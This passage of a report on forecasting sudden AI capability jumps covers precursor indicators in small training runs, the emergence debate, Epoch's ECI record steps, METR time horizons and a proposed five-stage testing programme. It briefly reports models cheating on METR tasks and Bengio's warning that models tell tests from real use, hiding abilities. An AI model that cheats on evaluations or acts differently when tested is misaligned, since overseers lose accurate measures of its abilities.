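For comparison, a forecaster who had seen these runs but had no indicator could predict that the next model would learn to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. That interval is 1,750 steps wide, but she could give it before training began. Using the precursor makes the forecast about six times as precise but gives a much shorter lead time.

Howe then froze the whole rule, including the interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and published it in his code repository. He trained ten new models for each of two blind tests and scored them once.

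| Change from the original runs | Intervals correct | Rank correlation | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0.988 | 1,012 steps |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0.952 | 987.5 steps |

Nine out of ten is what a 90% interval should achieve on average, but ten tests are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74%.

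### Runs in which the ability could not form

Howe built 15 negative runs to measure false alarms. He removed all repetition from the text in ten of them and used models with one layer in the other five. None of the 15 learned to copy, and none set off an alarm.

He had predicted that the previous-token head would form even in the ten runs without repetition and cause false alarms, but its score there never rose above 0.061. In this language the next token depends only on the current one, so looking one token further back is useless unless the text repeats. This made the test easy, which is partly why the precursor passed.

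He then designed a language to make his own rule fail. Its next token also depends on the previous one, so a model benefits from a previous-token head whether or not it learns to copy. He needed three attempts to get this right. In one earlier version, the models couldn't learn the dependence, so they had no use for the head. In the other, they had so much else to learn that training ended before they could copy.

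In the final version, the simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs in which copying was impossible. The alarms came between steps 650 and 4,400.

Howe addressed this with a combined rule, registered before the test. It raises an alarm only at a checkpoint where the previous-token head has formed and the model's copying has begun to improve slightly. The slight improvement was unreliable by itself. In the original 30 runs it did not predict when the ability would appear (a rank correlation of −0.03), and in the new language it gave temporary false alarms in two of the ten runs that learned to copy. The combined rule gave no false alarms on the ten blocked runs in either language. In the new language, its alarms also came in the same order as the ability appeared across the ten successful runs, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

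Across all his language-model experiments, Howe built 33 blocked runs, and the rule suited to each language gave no false alarm on any of them. By the formula for zero false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 8.7%

If the true rate were that high and the event occurred in 2% of runs, only about 19% of alarms would be genuine, even if the rule caught every event.

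The limit of 8.7% also applies only to runs like these 33. For the ten blocked runs in the harder language alone, zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The simple rule would have given ten false alarms in the 33 runs, a rate of 30%, but that rate depends on how many runs he chose to build in the language designed to defeat the rule. With 20 more such runs, it would have been 57%.

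Real training runs are also likely to fail for less clear-cut reasons than the 33 blocked runs, each of which either had no repetition in its text or had only one layer. The work of Aoyama and colleagues suggests a harder test, using text whose repetition is too unreliable for induction heads to form. A model trained on such text might benefit somewhat from a previous-token head but never learn to copy. Howe built no runs of this kind. He considers a library of blocked runs the part of his work that frontier developers could most easily adopt.

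### A forecast in proportion to the time elapsed

The lead time of 975 steps depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the alarm and the event became 2.27 times as long, and when he halved the batch (the amount of text per step), it became 2.35 times as long. A gap of about 2,200 steps is far outside the frozen interval of 825 to 1,125. The first two blind tests had succeeded because the changes he made in them happened to have little effect on the pace of training.

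He then looked for something that had stayed constant. In 80 runs, covering both languages and all the changes in settings, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event. The figure ranged from 73.9% to 89.8%, although the events themselves came up to three times as late in some runs as in others. The final rule is therefore a proportion:

event ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times that step

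If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the central forecast is step 5,950. The interval starts at 1.11 × 5,000 = 5,550 and ends at 1.36 × 5,000 = 6,800, so the lead time is between 550 and 1,800 steps.

This interval is 1,250 steps wide, about four times as wide as the old one. For the original settings, it is not much narrower than the 1,750-step interval a forecaster could give without any indicator. The proportional rule is more useful when the settings change. If a lower learning rate delays the precursor to step 10,000 and the event to step 11,900, the proportional interval, 11,100 to 13,600, contains the event, but the fixed one ends too early, at 11,125.

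Howe had found the proportion by looking at finished runs, so he fixed the interval before running a third blind test at a new learning rate. All five events fell inside it, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the step of the alarm, and there were no false alarms on new blocked runs. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The observed ratios cover only a small part of the interval, so a narrower one might work, but he would need many more runs to justify it.

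Nobody knows why the precursor appears about five sixths of the way to the event. Howe hypothesizes that the different things a model could learn compete for its training signal, which would delay both the event and the gap before it.

Unlike a time-to-failure fit, the proportional rule ignores how fast the previous-token score is rising and uses only the step at which it crosses 0.10. The event it forecasts is a finite score that the tester can observe. Its constants come from other runs that have already finished, whereas both the shape and the date of a hyperbola fitted to METR's time horizons have to come from the one history being forecast. The rule's forecast is clearly wrong if the model in the example still can't copy at step 6,800, while a forecaster who keeps refitting a curve can always produce a later date.

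However, the rule needs a natural starting point. A training run begins at step 0, but the history of AI models has no equivalent. If a signal appeared at the start of 2026, a forecaster using the rule would predict the event about 16 months later if she counted from 2019, and about 32 months later if she counted from 2012.

### Monitors that failed on new runs

Before turning to language models, Howe tested forecasts of grokking on 466 existing training runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on recognising handwritten digits. Many runs included changes to the training recipe that altered the timing of generalisation by up to a factor of 100.

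His companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), describes one such change, an additional training signal that pushes the network to treat certain inputs alike. When the signal encoded that a + b equals b + a, all 15 runs generalised, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. When it grouped the numbers in a way unrelated to the task, only one of 15 runs generalised.

On digit recognition with the ordinary training recipe, a monitor that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising. Howe reports a median warning of 18,000 steps on new runs that he had registered in advance.

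He then took monitors tuned on ordinary runs and applied them to runs with a changed recipe. One monitor tracked the weight norm, the overall size of the network's parameters. Its median lead time fell to zero, because the new recipe held the norm at values where ordinary runs never generalise. The combined monitor also failed, because it relied on background measurements such as the norm to keep false alarms low, and the new recipe had changed those measurements.

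The monitor that Howe had tuned to avoid false alarms missed events under a new training recipe. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning after the change, but its alarms were harder to trust because it tended to give false ones when blocked runs resembled successful ones.

He found a partial solution by accepting the probe's alarms only when the weight norm was in a range that earlier research had found suitable for generalisation. This gave 12,400 steps of warning under the new recipe without missing an event. He based the range on knowledge of how grokking works, not on a fit to the ordinary runs. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work for digits, or vice versa.

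In one set of arithmetic runs, no monitor could give useful warnings while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Some of the blocked networks had learned much of the right structure but could not generalise. These networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before generalising.

The signal with the longest lead time in the project also failed. It was a spectral signal that Howe could compute without knowing the correct answers to the task, and it initially gave a median lead time of 34,200 steps, three times that of the combined monitor. When he ran a confirmation test that he had registered in advance, the signal gave false alarms on new blocked runs. It had mostly been detecting his changes to the training recipe instead of the approach of generalisation.

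### One author and one ability

Howe is the only author of the paper, a preprint with no known peer review or independent replication. He registered his rules and predictions as dated entries in his own public code repository. Git takes those dates from the author's computer, so they are weaker evidence than the independent timestamps that Sornette's group obtained for its bubble forecasts. However, he reports many failed predictions, including four results that met conditions he had set in advance for abandoning a claim, which makes it less likely that he published only what worked. Replication would need little computing power, since all the runs fitted on one graphics card.

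The language-model results concern a single ability. The models in the blind tests had two layers and learned artificial languages. The public models examined had at most about a billion parameters, and their checkpoints are too far apart to test the factor of 1.19.

Copying was also an unusually favourable choice, because other researchers had already worked out which component forms first. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor and that his method can test candidate precursors but not find them.

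Even for language models, it is unclear how much a forecast of copying reveals about broader abilities. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational. Aoyama and colleagues cite later research that found a different kind of head responsible for learning a task from a few examples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same question. An ability can also fade after it appears. In the smallest Pythia model, the induction score reached 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens.

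## What the record of frontier model releases can show

Howe trained another model when he needed another event, but nobody can do that with frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Forecasters have to work with the models that companies have released, and sudden gains between those releases have been rare. How rare they are depends partly on how people score the models, which researchers have argued about since 2022.

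### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. The paper plots accuracy against scale on many tasks. Krakauer and colleagues recount that on some of these tasks, accuracy stayed near zero across several model sizes and then rose steeply.

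Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method creates most of these leaps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, reviews the argument. Most of the apparent leaps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, came from tasks with multiple-choice or exact-match scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

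Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and an answer counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The exact-match score, which counts an answer only if every token is correct, gains 10 points as accuracy per token rises from 60% to 80%, and 80 points as accuracy rises by about as much again, from 80% to 99%. Schaeffer's team rescored exact-match tasks by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, and the curves became smoother and easier to predict.

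Too few data points can also make a smooth curve look abrupt. Some plots of emergence spread five models over many orders of magnitude of computing power. Shah and colleagues cite work by Ruan and colleagues, who used a different method to accurately predict abilities that Wei's team had called emergent.

If partial credit rises steadily before the exact-match score does, forecasters can watch it as a precursor. But Shah and colleagues see two problems. First, people often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a nearly correct program may not run at all, and forecasters may be unable to predict that result from the smoother score. Second, researchers tend to find the smooth measure only after the jump, but forecasters need to know beforehand which measure to watch. For some tasks, such as writing working code, there is no obvious candidate.

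The dispute was still unresolved in 2025. Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies question how widely Schaeffer's reply applies. They also object to the word "emergence", which in physics means that a system reorganises in a way that permits a new and simpler description, as when the motion of countless molecules becomes the flow of a fluid. This need not happen abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still warns that specific capabilities can appear unpredictably. For someone building an indicator, the useful advice from the dispute is to state the scoring rule along with the event, because the same models can show a jump under one rule and steady progress under another.

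### Twenty-two steps in the record score

The ECI avoids some of these difficulties by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how sharply scores rise on that benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

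Suppose α is 1 and four successive models have a capability C that is 4 units below the benchmark's difficulty, 2 below, equal to it, and 2 above. They score 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The rise from 12% to 50% looks like a leap, although C rose by the same amount each time. Fitting many benchmarks of different difficulty together should remove this effect, so a large step in the ECI is better evidence of a broad gain than a large step on one test.

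Epoch AI's 2026 table of ECI scores runs from GPT-4, released in March 2023 with a score of 125.8, to GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026 with 161.3. After GPT-4, 22 models set a new record, raising it by an average of 1.6 points each. The two largest increases came from OpenAI's o1-preview, which raised the record by 5.9 points in September 2024, and o1, which raised it by 6.2 in December. No other model raised it by as much as 3 points. OpenAI trained o1-preview and o1 with the same new method, which produced the first "reasoning models", models that work through a problem at length before they answer.

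Whether these steps are capability jumps depends on the trend they are compared with. The score rose by about 3.3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which held the record before o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 since. Its earlier rate is faster than 3.3 because its data go back to December 2021, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The previous record was 84 days old when o1-preview came out and 96 days old when o1 did. The next table compares the two steps with all three trends.

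| Trend | Expected before o1-preview | Excess of o1-preview | Expected before o1 | Excess of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points a year | 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 8 points a year | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 15 points a year | 3.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

With a margin of 3 points, the record contains two jumps under either of the slower trends and none under the fastest. But a forecaster in August 2024 could not have used the fastest trend, because it is based partly on o1-preview and o1, which had not yet been released. Including a jump in the data used to calculate a trend also makes the jump look smaller relative to that trend.

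Progress stayed fast afterwards, with the record rising by 18.6 points in the 16 months from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 14 points a year, without another jump of that size. The new method therefore seems to have brought both a sudden gain and faster subsequent progress, and an indicator that predicts one would not necessarily predict the other.

Measurement error is less of a concern for o1 than the table of 22 steps suggests. In that table, the interval for o1-mini, the previous record holder, reaches up to 141.2, and the interval for o1 reaches down to 140.1. This slight overlap is weak evidence either way, because two scores can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap. In a later table from Epoch AI, the 90% interval for o1-mini ends at 138.0 and the one for o1 begins at 140.9, so they do not overlap. Many of the smaller steps are less certain, because Epoch counts any increase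 as a new record, however small, and the scores shift slightly whenever it refits the index.

Companies also decide how to divide their progress into releases. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day. If it had waited and released only o1, the table would show a single step of 12.7 points, twice the largest step in the actual record. On six days, two record-breaking models came out, so the 22 steps fell on only 16 days.

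### The chance of a larger step

The rule for records gives a first estimate, assuming step sizes are exchangeable. The 23rd step has a 1 in 23 chance (about 4%) of being the largest yet and a 2 in 23 chance (about 9%) of exceeding the second largest, o1-preview's 5.9 points. The chance of at least one new record in the next 11 steps is 11/(22 + 11), or a third. Counting one step per release day instead raises the first two figures to about 6% and 12%.

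One reason to doubt the assumption behind these numbers is that progress had less time to accumulate between later records. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, while later leaders held it for a median of about seven weeks. Comparing how far each record exceeded a trend would help with this, but the results would again depend on the choice of trend.

The two largest steps also share a cause, because o1 was the full version of the model OpenAI had previewed three months earlier. A forecaster who treats them as independent events therefore counts one discovery twice. The two steps are also consecutive when counted by release day, but that proves nothing by itself, since the two largest of 16 steps in random order would be consecutive one time in eight.

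If an analyst counts one jump in about 12 quarters, the estimated base rate is 8% per quarter, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 38%. Over that range, an indicator with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would have a precision between about 2% and 83%. The release record is therefore not enough to tell whether most of the indicator's alarms would be true or false.

Newer models don't solve this problem quickly. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, has since put the frontier at 174. But it gives GPT-4 a score of 122, not the 125.8 in the older table, so a forecaster can't simply add its latest figure to that table and treat the difference as another step.

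### How Epoch dates an acceleration

A change in the speed of progress is easier to look for than a single jump because it affects many releases. Ho and colleagues fit two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of record-setting models, and use an algorithm to choose the breakpoint's date. They then divide the slope after the break by the slope before it, and count an acceleration if the ratio exceeds their threshold of 2.

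They found a break in the real record in April 2024. In their units, progress ran at 0.352 a year before the break and 0.689 a year after it, a ratio of 1.95 by their calculation. That was just short of their threshold for a detection, but it would have passed a threshold of 1.9. Epoch AI later reported that the ECI had accelerated by 90% in that same month, and that METR's time horizons had accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

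Ho's team also tested its method on artificial histories, some with a known acceleration and some with none, a check that many earthquake researchers had skipped. At moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months of its start. But on histories without acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

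With a false-alarm rate of 38%, a flag would multiply the odds of an acceleration by only about 2.6 (1/0.38), even if the method caught every acceleration. If 10% of periods contain one, only about 23% of flags would be correct even then. The researchers therefore recommend using the method, which they call ad hoc, alongside other evidence to flag periods that deserve a closer look. It detects an acceleration only after it has begun, so it gives no advance warning.

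The date of the break is puzzling because OpenAI released the first reasoning models five months later, in September 2024. One possible explanation is that the method fits two lines that must meet at a point. These lines can change slope but can't jump, so a sudden gain in September can pull the estimated break to an earlier date. Alternatively, progress may really have sped up before September. Between April and June, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of them a reasoning model, raised the record by 2.4 points in ten weeks, a pace of about 12 points a year. Two models are too few to decide between the explanations.

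In a more thorough analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to several versions of the data. One was a single straight line, and another fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, which allows a step as well as a change of slope. A third used the Bayesian information criterion, which Bell's team also used to compare curves for volcanoes, to choose between one line and two. Epoch reports that its main conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data.

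One of these preparations interpolates a value for each day between records. Epoch did this because more frequent releases can look like faster progress even when the underlying pace is the same. But interpolation turns about twenty records into more than a thousand data points, and neighbouring points contain nearly the same information. A criterion that treats their errors as independent will overstate how certain the break is, as happened when seismologists fitted curves to running totals of earthquakes.

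The ECI and METR's time horizons both show an acceleration, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because they measure many of the same models. Ho's team found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). The two accelerations also differ by six months in date and by more than a factor of two in size.

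### One record, several speeds

*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, shows how much the starting date matters by estimating the time horizon's doubling time from three different starting years. The last column below shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 5 hours to a working month (167 hours) at each rate.

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year | From 5 hours to a working month |
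|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

Shorter windows give shorter doubling times. A single change to a faster exponential in 2024 would produce this pattern, because the window from 2023 includes both the slow period and the fast one, so the pattern does not by itself justify the hyperbolas that people are tempted to fit to these data. The estimate from the shortest window is also the most sensitive to each model, because that window contains the fewest models.

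How METR treats cheating can matter even more. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it handled tasks on which the model cheated. The estimate falls if those tasks count as failures and rises if they count as successes. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or more than four doublings, which is about a year and eight months of progress at the rate from 2023.

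The software around a model, often called a harness, makes a similar difference. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can look back at. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and, on the same day, at 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. If the higher score were compared with an earlier model's score on the standard harness, 37 points of the apparent jump would come from the harness.

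The higher score is still valid, because a company that deploys the model with the better harness gets the better performance, and a planner may care about that. Shah and colleagues point out that a new technique of this kind can be destabilising if outsiders discover it, because it may suddenly improve models already in wide use that passed their safety tests without it. A monitor attached to training would miss this improvement, just as it would miss the jump in arithmetic after a change in prompting.

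### How often technologies jump

With so few AI releases to count, forecasters look at other technologies. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, searched history for sudden progress on measures that people were working to improve. As Shah and colleagues report, they found several events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress, at the earlier rate, on at least one measure. They concluded that the base rate for such a discontinuity in AI is relatively low.

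Their search shows that large discontinuities happen, but it is less suited to measuring how often. The researchers looked for examples, so the technologies they studied probably contain more jumps than a random selection would. This bias would raise the estimated frequency, which makes the low estimate more convincing. But a century's worth of progress is a very high bar, and a much smaller jump could still catch an AI company or a government unprepared.

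Shah and colleagues argue that jumps should be rare in areas that attract a lot of effort, because research there divides into many smaller problems. If overall progress is the sum of many independent advances, their surprises partly cancel. With 100 advances of similar size, the total varies a tenth as much, relative to its size, as each advance does. If the advances depend on one another, a breakthrough on one problem leaves the others as bottlenecks. But this argument holds only if the advances are largely independent, and a training method that improves mathematics, coding and science together, as reasoning training did, violates that condition.

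Their review of AI itself found that broad measures tend not to jump as models get larger. Performance on individual tasks does jump, but most reported jumps are no larger than 50 percentage points. In the literature, they found only a few cases in which performance went from chance to above 90% in one step. These included GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest for tasks that larger models do worse on. Both jumps followed roughly a tenfold or greater increase in training compute, so measurements at intermediate sizes might have shown a more gradual rise.

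A developer can use these findings, but they cover less than a forecaster of release dates would need. Shah and colleagues claim that capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. They don't claim the same about calendar time, and they expect that AI systems that do research could drastically speed up progress. Capabilities could therefore rise suddenly between two releases without contradicting their claim, if the inputs rose just as suddenly.

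Google DeepMind's safety plan also depends on how suddenly capabilities improve, because the company intends to test its safeguards on each generation of models before the next arrives. The plan can still work if surprises are not too large, too frequent or too general. The reviewers think a very different training technique could produce a discontinuous improvement, but consider this unlikely. The jumps at o1-preview and o1 are a plausible small example, and they appeared in an index built to measure general ability.

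### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers can learn something about a release before the large training run begins. They can train a series of small models with the same method, measure them, and extrapolate to the size of the planned model. Any warning this gives comes earlier than a signal from within the large run, such as Howe's previous-token head.

The predictions work best for averages over many tasks. According to Shah and colleagues, Owen (2024) extrapolated overall benchmark scores to models with ten times as much training compute and was wrong by up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using one-twentieth of the compute the target model needed. Scores on individual tasks were often unpredictable even when the average was predictable.

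Abilities that small models appear to lack entirely need other methods. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu et al., 2023) made the scoring finer by letting a model repeat a task until it succeeded. Suppose one model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and a larger one once in 1,000. If each gets 100 attempts, the first will score zero 99% of the time and the second 90% of the time, so a normal test would probably show no difference. Counting the attempts until the first success reveals the tenfold improvement. The paper used this method to predict how well a 2.4-billion-parameter model would perform on code generation before it was trained, with a deviation of 0.05%.

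That result is impressive, but it comes from one small model on one kind of task. The method needs an automatic way to recognise a correct answer, takes a lot of computation when successes are very rare, and can't help if the small models never succeed.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that this makes the ability to do it appear at a smaller model size. They varied the amount of extra training data and fitted a curve to the results to estimate the size at which the ability would appear without any. They tested this on four benchmarks where the answer was already known. In some cases they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability, but a developer doesn't know in advance whether hers is one of those cases.

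These distances are easier to compare with other warnings when expressed as lead times. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year.

| Prediction | Extrapolation in compute | Equivalent time at fourfold growth a year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen, overall benchmark scores | 10-fold | 20 months | Errors of up to 20 percentage points |
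| Gadre and colleagues, average of 17 tasks | 20-fold | 26 months | Within 1 percentage point |
| Snell and colleagues, whether an ability appears | Up to 4-fold | 12 months | Accurate in some cases |

The conversion is generous because it assumes that compute grows smoothly and nothing else changes. A company that increases its compute tenfold in one release would make Owen's 20 months of compute growth in a single step.

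Predictions of performance on single tasks often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could change the pattern completely. The 39% figure measures how often a regular trend exists, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. Still, a developer who finds a regular trend on one task has little reason to expect one on the next, and she should test the method on models she has already trained before relying on it.

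All of these methods assume that the large model will use the same recipe as the small ones. Ho's team tested a forecast over a period when the recipe changed. They extended the trend in record scores from the start of September 2024, days before o1-preview appeared, a date they chose as a hard case. Every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model. The forecast underestimated the following year's record scores, but only by a modest amount on their scale. This suggests that a yearly forecast can still be useful when the method changes, although the straight trend line gave no warning of the change.

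OpenAI could in principle have tried its new training method on a range of smaller models before o1 and extrapolated from those, but outsiders could not. Epoch's table gives no training compute figures for o1-preview, o1 or most of the later record holders, so anyone outside the companies who wants to predict the next model from smaller ones has to guess both its size and its training method.

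## How an indicator for frontier models could be checked

Testing an indicator on future frontier releases would take many years. The ECI record contains only two large steps in about three years, so at that rate ten would take about 15 years. If the indicator caught eight of those ten, the 95% interval for its true hit rate would still run from 44% to 97%. If the two recorded steps count as one event, because one new training method produced both, ten events would take about 30 years.

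She could collect events faster by pooling jumps in many abilities, at many developers and in models of many sizes. But jumps with a shared cause carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Statisticians estimate the loss from ρ, the correlation between results in the same group:

effective number of events = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of events and m is the number in each group. Suppose four new training techniques each produce ten jumps, and the indicator's results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The 40 jumps then count as about seven independent ones. Even 400 jumps, 100 per technique, would count as slightly fewer than eight. Measuring more abilities can't make up for a shortage of separate causes, so a tester also needs evidence from outside the release record.

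### Five stages of testing

The programme below has five stages, with the cheapest tests first so that most bad indicators fail before anyone spends much on them. Researchers have tried several of the stages separately, but putting one indicator through all five is still a proposal.

| Stage | Tried so far? | What failure would show | What success would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated data with no precursor | Yes, for changes in the speed of progress | Noise or bunched releases can produce the signal | That the indicator catches real jumps |
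| 2. Small runs with the ability blocked | Yes, for copying and grokking | The signal appears without the ability | That the indicator works for other abilities |
| 3. Larger runs under changed recipes | Only in small models | The rule's constants fit one recipe | That the rule will survive the next new recipe |
| 4. Past model generations replayed in order | Partly, with trend lines | The indicator misses known jumps or gives alarms in quiet periods | That anyone would have chosen it without hindsight |
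| 5. Live forecasts recorded before release | Some dates from fitted curves, but no frozen alarm rule | The indicator doesn't work on new frontier models | That a few hits were not luck |

In the first stage, the tester runs her whole search on simulated release histories, as Ho's team did with its method of dating accelerations. She should plant a precursor and a jump in some of these histories. If the indicator misses a planted precursor, its failure to find one in real data means little.

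The second stage uses blocked runs like Howe's. He requires at least five on each side of every split between fitting and testing, a minimum he adopted after a fit based on a single negative run proved worthless. A developer worried about an ability to exploit software flaws could remove all attack code from a small model's training text. She would have to check that the ability had not formed anyway, since the model might piece it together from ordinary programming text. She should also include some runs in which the suspected precursor helps with harmless debugging, because Howe's simple rule failed when the precursor was useful for something else.

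Howe has tried part of the third stage, but only with two-layer models. A fuller version would use models with billions of parameters and change the data, the learning rate and the network design, first one at a time and then together. It should include the reinforcement learning that developers apply after the initial training, because that kind of training produced the two large ECI steps. Howe advises recalibrating after any change that could alter how fast an ability develops. Frontier developers often change their training recipes, so they would probably have to repeat this stage for most new generations of models.

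In the fourth stage, the tester replays past releases in order and scores every one, including those without a jump. OpenAI recently published data suitable for this. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises his figures. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

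These thresholds look useful in hindsight, but Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious in advance that the abilities would appear at those levels. A fair test would give a forecaster only the figures up to GPT-3.5 and ask which abilities would appear at 0.91. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains that come entirely from later training, so an indicator based on it could miss a jump like the one at o1.

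Pachocki has also made a live forecast. He expects more new abilities as models reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a good reason to test more widely, but nobody could score the forecast in the fifth stage because he gives no specific ability, probability or deadline.

### A sample forecast

A forecast that can be scored might look like the one below, which uses invented numbers. It assumes that the best time horizon at 80% success is 5 hours at the end of 2026, and that the trend is a doubling every 89 days, the fastest of METR's estimates. On that trend, the time horizon would reach about 10 hours by the end of March 2027.

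| Item | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Ability | Completing software tasks without human help |
| Measure | METR's time horizon at 80% success, on the task suite in use on 31 December 2026. Tasks on which the model cheats count as failures |
| Threshold | At least 20 hours, with the lower end of the 95% interval above 10 hours |
| Window | Public releases from 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
| Probability | 40% |
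| Minimum and maximum size | 20 hours and 160 hours |
| Sizes, if the event occurs | 60% for 20 to 40 hours, 30% for 40 to 80 hours, 10% for 80 to 160 hours |
| Baseline | 8%, with the same distribution of sizes |
| Scoring rule | Logarithmic score relative to the baseline, using the highest qualifying result |
| Counts as failed | On 30 April 2027, if METR has published no qualifying result |

The 8% baseline comes from one jump in about 12 quarters of ECI scores. After an alarm from an indicator with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the probability of a jump would rise to about 41%, roughly the figure in the table. The forecaster should record a probability of about 2% for a quarter without an alarm, so that she has a score for every quarter.

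She gains 2.3 bits (log₂ of 40/8) if a jump of any size in the permitted range occurs, and loses 0.6 bits if none does. Because she and the baseline use the same distribution of jump sizes, the score tests her prediction of whether a jump will occur but not of how large it will be. A result above 160 hours would bring an infinite penalty, so the suite must contain tasks long enough to measure such a result.

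One failure would not refute the indicator, because an event correctly forecast at 40% doesn't happen 60% of the time. The forecaster should decide in advance when to abandon the indicator. Six failures in a row would be a reasonable threshold, since the chance of that is under 5% if the forecasts are independent and 40% is the right probability.

### One run, unknown precursors and private data

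Howe points out that a frontier developer has a single run of each model and no blocked run to compare it with. A developer could approximate this comparison by copying a checkpoint and continuing from it twice, once with the data the ability needs and once without. Two short branches take much less compute than a second full run. But a model copied late in training may already have learned most of the ability, so a branch is a weaker control than a run blocked from the start.

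For most abilities of concern, testers also have no precursor to test until interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, finds a candidate. The event can also be hard to observe. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. If an indicator correctly warned of such an ability but the tests missed it, the tester would record a false alarm.

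The developers also hold most of the data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, who will get checkpoints, source code and training data as each evaluation requires. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs. Anyone testing an early warning indicator would need the same access, but these agreements concern alignment and safeguards rather than forecasts of new abilities.

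Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they give evaluators less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research, another of the four, to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions. An evaluator inside the company could still test an indicator without breaching secrecy by publishing only the hash of a forecast until the model is released.

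### Alarms that prevent their own event

An alarm can lead a developer to prevent the jump it forecast. Suppose an indicator gives ten alarms, and a jump would follow four of them if training continued. If the developer halts two of those four runs in time, only two of the ten alarms appear correct, and the measured precision is 20% instead of 40%. Leaving out the halted runs doesn't solve the problem, because the developer probably halted the runs that looked most dangerous.

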